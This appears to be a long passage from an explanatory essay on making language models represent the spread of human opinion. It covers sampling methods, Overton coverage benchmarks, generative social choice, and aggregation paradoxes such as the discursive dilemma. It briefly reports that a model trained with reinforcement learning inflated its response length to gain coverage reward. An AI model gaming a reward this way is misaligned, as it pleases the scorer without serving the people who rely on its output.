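Temperature would be the right remedy in one case. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the lost variety to the people who rate responses during post-training. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct responses, raters tended to favour the one with more predictable wording. The paper derives that, when a set of responses is otherwise equally good, post-training raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than 1. A power of 2 would turn 60/30/10 into 78/20/2, and a temperature of 2 would exactly undo it. But raters on a political question probably don't find all the opinions equally good, and temperature can't correct for their preferences.

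### Methods that restore the spread

Post-training tends to narrow what a model writes, so several research groups have looked for ways to restore variety. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) replace the usual post-training with training on more than 90 tasks in which answers naturally vary, including opinion questions, ratings and random draws. All the tasks share one format, with a description, an input and an output. Many of the training sequences contain a single person's answers.

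Training starts from a base model. Each sequence gives the description and then several inputs and outputs in random order, and the loss applies only to the outputs. When the model predicts the first output, the description is its only information about the person, so it does best by spreading its probability over the answers people give. By the fifth output, the context includes four of that person's answers, and the model does best by narrowing its prediction to fit them. The model goes through the data only once, because repeated passes could lead it to memorise particular answers instead of learning how common they are.

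The researchers then compared answer shares on seven datasets not used in training, with three models each. Spectrum Tuning did better than the base model in 10 of the 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. Post-trained models did much worse than both. In a separate test, the models worked from only a description of each task and made 100 attempts at each of 22 tasks with many valid answers. The tuned version of Gemma produced an average of 40.5 different valid answers, and the standard post-trained version produced 6.2.

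The evidence on longer text is more limited. The tests included opinions that participants had written for the Habermas Machine study, and the tuned models predicted the words of those opinions about as well as the base models did and better than the post-trained ones. But nobody had the models write opinions and then counted the stances. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues also suspect that their models are best at short outputs.

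Verbalized Sampling needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. For the car question, the user could ask for the residents' positions with the share holding each, let a program draw one, and ask for an essay defending it. This uses the model's ability to estimate a distribution to emulate one. In creative writing, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did, and *Verbalized Sampling* reports that it recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found it no better than asking for all the answers in one list. That test counted distinct answers, so it doesn't show whether the stated probabilities, which a sampled essay depends on, are accurate.

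*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) also mainly measures variety. Its models learn during pretraining to write a short note on a document's topic and content before the document itself. Post-training then changes how the model writes from a note, but not how it chooses notes. On a story-writing test, this closed about 85% of the gap in diversity between the base model and the post-trained one. The method turns the two-step account into a way of training, but it preserves the spread of the pretraining text. A model trained this way might write about the car question from many angles, in proportions unrelated to the views of the city's residents.

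### When to draw, and whether to draw a person first

A developer who wants sampled essays must also decide how long each draw lasts. If the model makes a new draw for each essay, a user who asks for a second version has a 54% chance of getting an essay for a different policy. That helps a user who is collecting opinions but frustrates one who only wanted a better ending to the first essay. Drawing once per conversation prevents the switch and lets the model answer follow-up questions from the same position. Drawing once per user keeps the position the same across conversations, but then one user in ten only ever gets the case for open roads.

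Redrawing in the middle of a conversation is sometimes realistic, although an essay that wavered as a result would be a bad one. *Verbalized Sampling* includes simulated conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate part of a $2 payment to charity. The model proposes several replies at each turn, and the procedure picks one. In one example, the simulated person can't afford to give, then offers 10 cents, then decides to keep the money for groceries. People do waver like this, and with this method GPT-4.1 matched the human pattern of donations about as well as a smaller model trained on the real conversations.

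The developer could also draw a person first and then a stance for that person. Suppose half the residents live in the centre and split 80/15/5, while the other half live further out and split 40/45/15. Drawing a district and then a stance from that district's shares gives 60/30/10 overall, the same as drawing a stance from the whole city. Drawing the person first lets the essay have a believable author, such as a shopkeeper in the centre who worries about deliveries.

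The second draw must also be random. If the model picks a district and then writes that district's most common view, half its essays will favour permanent closure, half will favour weekend closure and none will favour open roads. A model that infers someone's view from "lives in the centre" alone will write stereotypes, because a person's background is a weak guide to their answers, as Hu and Collier found for subjective ratings.

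*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) offers some evidence that starting with individuals helps. In its method, a model writes personas and their perspectives before it produces a group's opinion shares. Across four models, the error in those shares was 8.4 to 26.4% lower than with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models of different communities. This result doesn't show whether essays improve too.

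### Objections to proportional sampling

Sampling one firm opinion assumes that the residents have firm opinions. The city's poll can't show whether many of them are undecided. If many are, a confident essay for open roads would represent hardly anyone, and a hesitant one would represent the group better.

Someone also has to choose the population. Sorensen and colleagues themselves ask whose distribution a general model like ChatGPT should match. If the city also counted an equal number of commuters, split 10/30/60, the combined shares would be 35/30/35, and essays for open roads would appear three and a half times as often. This is a serious difficulty, but it also applies to writing for the most common view, which would change from permanent closure to a tie between permanent closure and open roads.

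Harmful opinions are an especially hard problem for sampling. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a distributionally pluralistic model will give such opinions as often as people hold them. An opinion with 1% support would appear in about 10,000 of a million essays, whereas a model that always gave the most common view would never write it. They suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers. If three answers had 60%, 30% and 10% support and the developer ruled out the last, the other two would rise to about 67% and 33%. This seems sensible for an assistant, but the model would no longer match the population, and the developer's judgement would have partly replaced the poll. A researcher simulating the population might need the harmful opinions left in.

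The view also leaves each user's answer to chance. Two people who ask the car question have a 12% chance of receiving directly opposed essays, one for permanent closure and one for open roads, though neither did anything to cause the difference. Defenders can reply that the same thing happens to people who ask two different neighbours. They can also point to the danger of everyone getting the same advice, and Sorensen and colleagues cite work suggesting that unfairness grows when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. These replies have some force on questions of value, where no answer is simply correct, but none when a user asks which of two medicines is safer. Sorensen and colleagues themselves say that distributional pluralism may be a poor fit for settings such as customer support.

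The neighbour comparison also leaves out that people know when they are talking to a neighbour. A user who gets one essay from an assistant can't tell that its view was drawn at random, and may well take it for the model's considered judgement. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that models often give confident but inconsistent advice and that this advice affects users' decisions. Sampling would make the essays inconsistent by design. The developer could add an honest label, such as "This is the view of one resident in ten, chosen at random", which would suit a user who asked what a resident might think. But a user who wanted help making up their mind would reasonably want to know what the other residents think too.

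## The view that the essay should set out the range of opinions

A user who wants help making up their mind about cars in the city centre could get all three of the residents' views in one essay. Sorensen and colleagues argue more generally that when a question has several reasonable answers and a model gives only one, its choice may be idiosyncratic or biased. They add that giving all the answers encourages the reader to weigh several judgements rather than react quickly.

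The argument is stronger for a model trained on a survey than for a columnist. A columnist who argues for permanent closure presumably believes in it. The model has only learned that 60% of residents chose that answer, and the poll didn't show which residents were right. The model therefore has no conviction of its own to report, but it has information about how residents disagree. It may also write for thousands of readers, while a columnist is one of many people writing on the subject. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, warn that models risk distorting public deliberation when they misrepresent or leave out viewpoints.

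This argument depends on the model being able to explain accurately why people disagree, but the poll recorded only what residents chose, so the reasons in the essay have to come from the rest of the model's training. An essay could give the correct share of residents who chose "never" and then attribute to them an argument about deliveries that few of them would recognise as their own.

A post-trained assistant also has leanings. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI responses on 20 political issues. The default responses of four of the five models won more approval from the liberal side. The gap was largest for GPT 5.4, which scored 0.72 with the liberal side and 0.60 with the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a model could slant a survey of positions through the arguments it picks for each side.

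### Published norms for assistants

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their assistants, ChatGPT and Claude, for something close to a survey of positions on contested political questions. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The February 2025 version, as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, calls for fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources "without imposing an editorial stance". *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that OpenAI encourages thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions, as long as they don't promote an agenda.

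By default, Anthropic wants Claude to keep political opinions to itself unless a user asks for them, as a doctor or a bank clerk usually would. It also asks Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Companies that build products on Claude may change these defaults.

These norms don't settle what to write about cars, because this user solicited an opinion. Anthropic also wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints on request, so a user who asks for an essay in favour of weekend closure should get one. That rule doesn't clearly cover a user who asks for one opinion without saying which. In practice such a user may get several views, since *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) found that assistant training tends to make answers include more than one.

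### Three versions of the essay

The simplest survey of positions is an unweighted list. It might begin, "Some residents want the centre closed to cars for good, some only at weekends, and some not at all", and then give each group's reasons. This is all that Overton pluralism requires. But a reader can't tell from the list that six times as many residents hold the first view as the last.

A weighted list also gives the share of people who hold each view: "About six in ten residents want the centre closed for good, three in ten only at weekends, and one in ten not at all." Survey training should help, because it teaches the model these shares. Imam's European system had an average error of 4.5 percentage points, which would usually be accurate enough for "about six in ten". However, a model that gives the right probabilities to the answer letters may not state the same figures in prose.

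The third version is a short slate of statements in which every large enough group has its share. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) defines what that share should be. Suppose *n* people need a slate of *k* statements. Each person is matched to one statement, and each statement gets about *n*/*k* people. A group of at least *n*/*k* people has a legitimate complaint if there is a possible statement they would all rate at or above some level, while each of them rates their matched statement below that level. The slate satisfies balanced justified representation if people can be matched so that no group has such a complaint.

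The length of a slate determines which minorities are guaranteed a place on it. For example, a hundred residents might split 60/30/10 between permanent closure, weekend closure and open roads, with each accepting only statements in favour of their own policy. On a slate of ten, each statement stands for ten people, so six must be for permanent closure, three for weekend closure and one for open roads. On a slate of five, each stands for twenty, so three must be for permanent closure and one for weekend closure. The fifth can be for any policy, because the ten residents who want open roads are too few to be guaranteed it. On a slate of three, the guarantee requires only one statement for permanent closure, and all three could be for that policy.

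The equal matching is meant to prevent a large group from getting only one statement when its size warrants more. Fish and colleagues show that an older standard, justified representation, would accept a slate of three statements in which two thirds of the people get one and the remaining third get two. The older standard allows this because everyone in the majority has a statement they approve of.

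A simple procedure meets the new standard. It finds the statement with the highest score, where a statement's score is the lowest rating it gets from its *n*/*k* keenest supporters. It matches those supporters to the statement, sets them aside and repeats the search with everyone left. No group can then have a legitimate complaint. Just before the procedure set aside the first member of the group, the whole group was still unmatched, so it could have chosen the statement they all wanted. The statement it chose instead must have scored at least as high, so everyone matched to it, including that first member, rated it at least as high as the score of the group's statement.

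In practice, a language model writes the statements and predicts how each person would rate them, and the guarantee assumes it does both perfectly. Fish and colleagues tried the procedure on a hundred Americans' written opinions about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, and it produced five statements. In a new sample of a hundred people, 75 said one of the statements captured their opinion perfectly, and another 18 said one mostly did. That is encouraging, but a broad enough statement about privacy or user control could please people who disagree on the details. Like a consensus statement, a slate needs written opinions, and the poll has none.

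### Coverage and validity

A survey of positions can go wrong by leaving out a view that people hold or by including one that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani use a separate measure for each mistake:

Coverage = (views in the essay that people hold) / (all views that people hold)

Validity = (views in the essay that people hold) / (all views in the essay)

Suppose the essay gives all three of the residents' views and adds a fourth that no resident holds, that the city should ban cars only at night. Its coverage is 3/3 and its validity is 3/4. Coverage alone wouldn't reveal the mistake, and a model could raise its coverage by listing as many policies as possible. Wu and Bodhwani also want paraphrases removed before the views are counted, so that two wordings of the same view don't count as two.

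A view with 10% support adds as much to coverage as one with 60%. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore also use a weighted version, which adds up the shares of people whose views the response includes.

| Views in the essay | Coverage | Weighted coverage | Validity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent closure | 1/3 | 0.60 | 1/1 |
| Permanent closure, weekend closure | 2/3 | 0.90 | 2/2 |
| All three | 3/3 | 1.00 | 3/3 |
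| All three, plus a ban at night | 3/3 | 1.00 | 3/4 |
| Open roads, plus a ban at night | 1/3 | 0.10 | 1/2 |

An essay that argues only for permanent closure has perfect validity, so validity isn't enough by itself either. None of the three measures depends on whether the percentages in a weighted list are accurate, so an essay that gave 60% support to open roads and 10% to permanent closure would still get a perfect score on all of them.

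### How much of the range models cover

Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured coverage by asking people whether they felt represented. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions, 15 on American political disputes and 45 on broader topics such as work, religion and family. Each of 1,208 Americans took three questions. For each one, they wrote a short answer, rated how well responses from eight models represented their perspective, and voted on whether they agreed with other participants' answers.

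The researchers used the votes to sort participants into groups with similar views. A response covered a view if the people in that group gave it an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. By this standard, the models covered between 35% and 42% of the views on a question, after adjustment for the questions' difficulty. A model that covered exactly one view per question would have scored about 17%. Only 69% of the views were covered by at least one of the eight models.

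The weighted scores are harder to reconcile with the view that the essay should survey the range of opinions. The eight models averaged 0.48, while an ideal modal essay, which represented only the largest group on each question, would score 0.524. Only DeepSeek V3, at 0.530, beat that. But this overstates how well a real modal essay would do, because it assumes that the largest group would feel represented. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who share a view often disagree about whether a response expresses it, which makes large groups hard to satisfy.

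Stray and colleagues object that this kind of score always improves as a response adds more views, although a longer response is harder to read and one group's view may put another group off. This is a fair criticism of coverage as a formula, but less fair to OvertonBench, which uses people's ratings to decide what counts. An essay that buried a view in a long list could get low ratings from the people who hold it.

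Covering more views may not make a model look more neutral. Across seven models and the 15 political questions, models with higher coverage tended to be the ones that people in another study had judged more slanted. The correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41, which could easily be chance with only seven models. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models' coverage fell when the user revealed a belief, so a resident who mentions hating traffic may get a narrower essay.

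### Training a model to cover more views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to give a range of views without being asked. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to a prompt and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each response lists its perspectives and then summarises them in prose. A program compares the list with a set of reference views and matches each reference to at most one item, so one vague sentence can't count for several views. A response can earn up to 1.5 points for coverage, 0.3 for avoiding repetition and 0.2 for format.

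Without the points for avoiding repetition, a three-billion-parameter model wrote longer and longer responses as training went on, which Fu and colleagues describe as inflating length to gain coverage. Including the points stabilized the length and slightly improved coverage.

But the score has no term for validity. If an essay lists the residents' three views and adds a ban at night, the ban doesn't lower its score, because the essay covers every reference and all four items are different. Repeating permanent closure in other words would lower the score, so the training discourages padding with paraphrases but not with views that nobody holds.

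On held-out questions of the same kind as the training data, the trained eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged 47.2 out of 100 on a test of how well its responses expressed the reference views. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, averaged 39.2 when the prompt asked for a range of perspectives. The untrained Qwen3 averaged 27.3 with such a prompt.

A language model generated the reference views, and people only reviewed them afterwards. The result therefore shows that Qwen3 learned to list the views another model had listed, which may not match what any population thinks. OvertonBench is a better test because its views come from people. On an adjusted version of it, GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 and Qwen3 scored 0.428, up from 0.337 before training.

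A language model replaced the human raters in that version, which makes the results somewhat less certain. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried a similar substitution, the predicted scores ranked the models much as people had, with an average correlation of 0.88. But on the political questions, the judge model scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.329, well above the 0.226 from people's ratings, which lifted it from second-last place to second. With errors that large possible, the gap of 0.013 between Qwen3 and GPT-5.4 is far too small to rank them.

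### The reader asked for one opinion

The obvious objection to an essay that sets out several views is that it doesn't do what the user asked. Someone who wants a speech for a school debate, or a text to argue against, has no use for three views in one essay. A human respondent wouldn't write such an essay either, which matters if the model is standing in for one. Sorensen and colleagues also acknowledge that the approach needs long responses, so it can't help when the user wants a single sentence.

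A defender can say that many readers like the broader answer nearly as much as one that takes their side. Stray and colleagues compared one-sided responses from GPT 5.4 with two-sided ones, which had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. Readers gave a one-sided response about 0.75 when it took their side and less than 0.5 when it took the other. The two-sided response scored 0.68 with conservatives and 0.69 with liberals. For each issue, the researchers also excluded any response if another scored higher with one group and at least as high with the other. Among the remaining responses, the two-sided one had the most equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues.

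By these averages, a one-sided essay gets higher approval than a two-sided one only when more than about 78% of its readers already agree with it. If 60% agree, its average approval is about 0.64, compared with 0.685 for the two-sided essay. The city's residents would therefore approve less, on average, of an essay for permanent closure than of one that gave both sides, at least if the calculation for two views also holds for their three.

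However, the people in the study were rating answers to other people's questions, and nobody had asked for an essay with one opinion. They might have been less pleased with a two-sided answer if they had asked for a one-sided one themselves. The figures are better evidence for giving two-sided answers to political questions by default than for overriding a user's instructions. If the user wants one opinion, the model could ask which, or give the range in a sentence or two before defending one view.

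### False balance

Giving every view equal space can mislead readers about how much support each one has. If 95% of residents want a new tram line and 5% don't, an essay with two paragraphs for each side makes the city look evenly split. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, which would prevent this, though they noted in 2024 that models struggled to do so.

Another solution is to divide the space in proportion to support, but this works badly for small groups. In a 600-word essay, the 5% who oppose the tram would get 30 words, barely enough to state their position and not enough to defend it. It is better to state the figure and then give each view the space its argument needs, so that the reader can see both how few people oppose the tram and why.

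Some readers will object even to a weighted list. In Stray and colleagues' study, conservatives' approval on abortion was 26% lower for the two-sided response than for the one that took their side. One reader of a two-sided response on school vouchers complained, "There are not two sides of this coin". The researchers attribute the large drops to disapproval of including the other side at all, and adding the right percentage won't resolve that objection. Such complaints were uncommon, however, and readers gave very low ratings to only 4% of the two-sided responses, compared with 14% of the one-sided ones.

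### Which views count as reasonable

Someone has to decide which views belong in the essay. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, grouping similar answers, and then polling again on which answers are reasonable, with a minimum level of support. The view of the residents who want open roads would be included with a minimum of 5% but not 15%, and a poll can't determine which minimum is right.

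Coverage also depends on how finely the views are divided. If the questionnaire splits permanent closure into three versions, an essay that describes only those three covers three of the five views, while an essay that describes weekend closure and open roads, the only alternatives to permanent closure, covers two. Wu and Bodhwani make a similar point about systems that combine several models with equal weight, where splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. Weighted coverage avoids part of the problem, because permanent closure counts for 60% however many versions it has.

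The hardest objection is that popularity isn't evidence of truth. Sorensen and colleagues count a widely held answer as reasonable even if no evidence supports it, so their definition includes popular mistakes. They set aside questions with a correct answer, but an answer can also count as correct because the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds agree with it.

Stray and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by choosing questions about values, such as whether people favour carbon taxes, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. The car question involves both. A poll of residents is good evidence of whether they think quiet streets are worth a longer walk, but poor evidence of whether shops would lose trade. An essay could report that many opponents of closure fear for the shops, but it should then say what happened to shops in cities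 that closed their centres, which a model can't learn from the residents' answers.

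## Whether answer shares on separate questions can settle a whole essay

Someone writing an essay in favour of closing the city centre to cars will probably also say how people should get into town instead and who should pay for it. Survey training usually teaches a model the answer shares for each question separately, because the loss covers one question at a time. A model can therefore match every share and still write essays with a combination of positions that no resident holds.

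### Three residents and three questions

Suppose the city asks three residents whether to close the centre to cars, whether to build a new tram line, and whether to leave local taxes as they are. A nurse wants the closure and the tram, and accepts higher taxes to pay for them. A cyclist wants the closure but sees no need for a tram, so taxes can stay as they are. A shopkeeper wants to keep the cars and pay for the tram with parking fees, so taxes can stay as they are too.

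| Resident | Close the centre? | Build the tram? | Leave taxes alone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyclist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shopkeeper | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two of the three residents answer yes to each question. Combining the majority answers in an essay would therefore produce a proposal for closing the centre to cars, building a new tram and not raising taxes. None of the residents wants that package, and the city couldn't afford it because it would lose its parking fees. In *The paradox of multiple elections*, Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) study votes of this kind, in which the winning combination can be the one with the fewest supporters.

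Sampling each answer separately doesn't help. The model says yes to each question with probability 2/3, so it writes the yes-yes-yes essay with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/27. The same multiplication gives the other packages:

| Package | Share of residents | Share of essays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes to all three | 0 | 8/27 |
| The nurse's, the cyclist's or the shopkeeper's | 9/27 each | 4/27 each |
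| Yes to one question only (three packages) | 0 | 2/27 each |
| No to all three | 0 | 1/27 |

Of every 27 essays, 15 defend a package nobody holds, and essays that answer yes to all three questions are twice as common as essays that defend the nurse's package. The total variation distance between essays and residents is 0 on each question alone, but 15/27, or about 0.56, on whole packages.

The shares contain too little information to settle a whole essay. Three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations of answers, and it takes seven numbers to describe how common they are (the eighth follows because they add up to 100%), but the shares supply only three. If two residents said yes to everything and one said no to everything, the share of yes answers would still be two thirds on each question, but an essay that answered yes to all three would match the views of two thirds of the group.

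Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, give an even smaller example with two questions that each split 50/50. In one population, each person gives the same answer to both questions, while in the other, each person gives opposite answers. The shares are identical in the two populations, but no combination of answers appears in both. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) notes that when a model produces a separate distribution for each question, the synthetic respondents depend on how someone links those distributions.

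Large majorities on separate questions narrow the range for how many people gave the majority answer to all of them. If 90% of residents say yes to each of three questions, at most 30% said no to at least one, so at least 70% said yes to all three. With majorities of two thirds, the share who said yes to all three can be anything from zero to two thirds.

Real votes produce such packages too. In November 1990, voters in Los Angeles County voted on 28 statewide propositions. Brams and colleagues examined about 1.8 million ballots and found none that matched the winning side on all 28. The 268 million possible combinations of yes and no make this less surprising, so three environmental bond issues on the same ballot are better evidence. The winning answers were yes, no and yes. Fewer than 6% of voters chose that combination, while 26% voted yes on all three and 25% voted no on all three.

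### When the majority answers contradict each other

If the questions are logically linked, the most common answers may contradict each other as well as being unpopular as a package. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, illustrate this problem, the discursive dilemma, with a court of three judges. Under the law, a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge thinks that both conditions hold and finds the defendant liable. Another accepts only the contract and the third accepts only the breach, so neither finds the defendant liable. By two votes to one on each question, the court decides that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant isn't liable.

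The same thing could happen with the car question. Suppose all residents agree that the city should close the centre to cars if, and only if, closure would clean the air and spare the shops. A third of them expect both. Another third expect cleaner air but harm to the shops, and the rest expect no harm to the shops but no cleaner air. Two thirds therefore oppose closure. An essay that followed the majority on each point would argue that closure would clean the air and spare the shops, and then conclude that the city should not close the centre.

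A model cannot detect this from totals. List and Pettit construct another court, in which two judges accept the contract and the breach but deny liability, while the third rejects the contract and the breach but finds liability. All three contradict themselves, yet their totals are the same as those of the court whose judges are each consistent, so a model trained on totals would get the same data from either court.

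The Ostrogorski paradox can arise when people choose between whole programmes. Grandi analyses it alongside the discursive dilemma in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*. Suppose two residents say yes to the closure, the tram and unchanged taxes, while three others each say yes to a different one of these and no to the rest. Yes then wins on every question by three votes to two. Now suppose one party promises yes to everything, another promises no to everything, and each resident votes for the party they agree with on more questions. The "no" party wins by three votes to two, although a majority disagrees with it on each question.

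In *Two aggregation paradoxes in social decision making*, Pigozzi (2005) distinguishes the discursive dilemma, which produces a logical inconsistency, from the Ostrogorski paradox, in which the result depends on the level at which the group combines its votes. A developer who asks residents to choose between two finished essays may therefore get the opposite essay from a developer who assembles one from their answers to separate questions.

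### What the impossibility results imply for essays

A developer can't guarantee coherent essays by replacing majority voting with another rule applied question by question. List and Pettit's theorem covers rules that combine people's judgments on linked propositions into one collective set. No such rule can always produce a complete and consistent set if it accepts every possible mix of consistent people, gives everyone equal weight, and decides each proposition only from the answers to that proposition, in the same way for each.

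The theorem proves that every such rule fails for some possible group, but not how often this happens with real groups. Grandi shows that, with an odd number of people, majority voting gives consistent answers if each constraint links no more than two questions. If no resident wants both a closed centre and free parking in it, there can't be a majority for each, because any two majorities share at least one member. The tram budget links three answers, so this result doesn't cover it. List and Pettit add that majority answers stay consistent when people's views have enough structure, for example when residents can line up in a single order so that, on every question, everyone who says yes stands to one side of everyone who says no.

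More importantly, the theorem is about collective judgments, and an essay doesn't have to express one. A sampled essay can take all its positions from a single resident, and is then as consistent as that resident. An essay that surveys positions can include contradictory views, as long as it attributes them to different people.

Even a modal essay can avoid contradicting itself by giving some questions priority. A model could accept the majority views that the air would improve and the shops would survive, and conclude that the centre should close. Or it could start from the majority's opposition to closure and infer its other answers from that. The second approach seems more faithful to the residents, since the user asked about closure. But the essay would then have to deny either that the air would improve or that the shops would survive, and most residents believe each of these.

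### Which answers models put together

Whether models reproduce a group's combinations of answers is an empirical question. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of making a small model, Phi-3, answer as ten groups, including Germans, women, liberals and conservatives. The first was to name the group in the prompt. The second was to use OpinionGPT, a version of Phi-3 with a separate fine-tuned add-on for each group, trained on posts from Reddit forums such as AskAGerman. The researchers asked each version 193 questions from the World Values Survey, 500 times each.

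They then took each group's average answer to every question. For each pair of questions, they calculated the correlation between these averages across the ten groups, which is high if the groups that favour one thing also tend to favour the other. This gave them one table of correlations for people and one for each method. They then measured how well the entries in each method's table correlated with those in the human table. A correlation of 1 would mean the pattern was the same.

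Fine-tuning improved the answer shares more than prompting did for eight of the ten groups. But prompting scored higher on the links between questions, with 0.625 against 0.594 for fine-tuning. Two random halves of the human respondents scored 0.999. When the researchers merged the questions into 12 topics, such as religious values and security, the scores fell to 0.449 for fine-tuning and 0.362 for prompting.

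These figures describe groups, not individuals. If people in the centre support both the closure and the tram more than everyone else does, support for the two will correlate across districts, even if within each district the people who want one tend to oppose the other. OpinionGPT also learned from forum posts rather than survey answers. The study shows that a model can reproduce answer shares well and the links between answers poorly, but it doesn't directly test survey training.

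Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real Americans and had the models answer as those people. In the models' answers, opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in the human samples, and party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation.

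Correcting each question's shares did little to fix this. On one survey, it lowered the ratio from 1.73 to 1.54 for a Qwen model and from 2.80 to 2.43 for a Gemma model. Drawing each answer independently from the shares for the respondent's party made the correlations too weak, at 0.49 of the human level. So a model that draws only a stance on closure and fills in the rest from its general idea of a closure supporter will probably write a partisan whose opinions are too consistent, while one that draws every position separately will write someone whose opinions are too loosely related.

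*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* reports a similar gap in experiments where people choose between options that differ in several attributes. In this 2026 study, models came fairly close to human choices on each attribute, but not consistently on the full combinations.

### Groups hidden in the totals

Group membership can be treated as an answer to another question. The separate totals for "Do you live in the centre?" and "Should the centre close to cars?" don't show how people who live in the centre answered the second question. This is why the model in Wu and Bodhwani's example could swap the answers of two groups, one split 80/20 and the other 20/80, without changing the overall split. The total variation distance between the model's answers and the real ones would be 0 for the whole population but 0.6 within each group. Wu and Bodhwani present this as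 a mathematical possibility, not as something they observed in a model.

If the 80/20 group lives in the centre and the 20/80 group further out, the reversed model still writes the right number of essays supporting closure, so counting only the stances would not reveal its error. Four in five of the essays it writes as a central resident oppose closure, and four in five of those it writes as an outer resident support it.

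Training on each group's shares separately, with the group named in the prompt, gives the model the information it needs to avoid this reversal. The same problem can still occur within a group. If men and women in the centre disagree, a model could match the centre's overall shares but swap the men's and women's answers. Dividing the population further soon leaves too few respondents in each group. A poll of 1,000 residents, split by two districts, two sexes and five age bands, leaves about 50 people in each group, so a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Wu and Bodhwani also warn that a model may respond strongly to a group's name and show larger differences than the respondents do.

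### What each position can reply

Defenders of the modal view can say that the yes-yes-yes essay represents the nurse, the cyclist and the shopkeeper better than it seems. It agrees with each of them on two questions, for a total of six agreements. The nurse's package has only five, three with the nurse and one with each of the others. Brams and colleagues prove that the question-by-question winner always has the most total agreement, because total agreement is a sum over the questions and the majority answer makes each part as large as possible.

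The Ostrogorski example shows the weakness of this reply. The yes-yes-yes package has the most agreement there too, with nine out of fifteen possible agreements, yet three of the five residents disagree with it on two of the three questions. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer point out in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe’s Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* that a proposal that takes the majority answer on each question can fail to win majority support. A package with a high total can also be unaffordable.

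A modal essay could instead present the residents' most common combination of answers. At least one resident is then sure to hold it, but the share who do becomes small as the number of questions grows. The most common combination on the Los Angeles ballots was abstaining on all 28 propositions (1.75%), followed by voting no on all of them (1.72%). It seems wiser for a modal essay to give an opinion only on the question the user asked and say as little as possible about trams and taxes.

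The sampled view could fix this by drawing one resident instead of a set of answers. A third of the essays would then present all of the nurse's views, a third the cyclist's and a third the shopkeeper's. This solves the problem completely in principle, but a model trained on totals has no residents to draw from. The weak correlations within parties in Bang and colleagues' study show that drawing a group first doesn't solve it either.

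An essay that surveys the residents' positions is best suited to bare totals, because it can report them as they are: two in three residents want the closure, two in three want the tram, and two in three want taxes left alone. Readers may assume that a typical resident wants all three, so the essay should add that the three majorities may not be the same people. It goes beyond the data if it describes camps, for example by claiming that supporters of the closure also want the tram. The most useful fact for the council is that nobody wants all three, but the essay can't get that from the totals.

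### Training on whole respondents

Training on whole questionnaires would help under all three positions. Pollsters often have these, since a respondent usually answers many questions in one sitting, but when they publish only totals, readers can't tell which answers came from the same person. The loss function can stay the same if the prompt for each question includes the respondent's earlier answers.

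In the three-person example, the model learns to answer yes to closure with probability 2/3. After a yes to closure, it answers yes to the tram half the time, and after a yes to both, it always answers no to leaving taxes alone. The nurse's package therefore has probability 2/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/3, as do the cyclist's and the shopkeeper's. The lowest possible loss over the three questions falls from 1.91 to 1.10. The difference, 0.81, is the KL divergence from the residents' real packages to independently drawn ones, so it measures how much the separate shares leave out.

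Huang and colleagues tried this on a European survey of values and an international survey of teachers. Training on the answers in sequence improved the combinations of answers but usually made the shares on single questions less accurate. They therefore trained one model on single questions and another on complete questionnaires. The questionnaire model generates 16 full sets of answers for each respondent, and a program weights the sets so that the totals match the single-question model's predictions. The program never changes an answer within a set.

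Their method had the lowest error on combinations of related answers in all 12 comparisons. In one, a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model answered the values survey for countries not in its training data. The error on single questions was 0.014 (0 would be a perfect match), the same as with ordinary single-question training, while the error on combinations fell from 0.039 to 0.009. In a test on new questions, the error on combinations still fell from 0.042 to 0.022 with only 1,000 respondents to train on.

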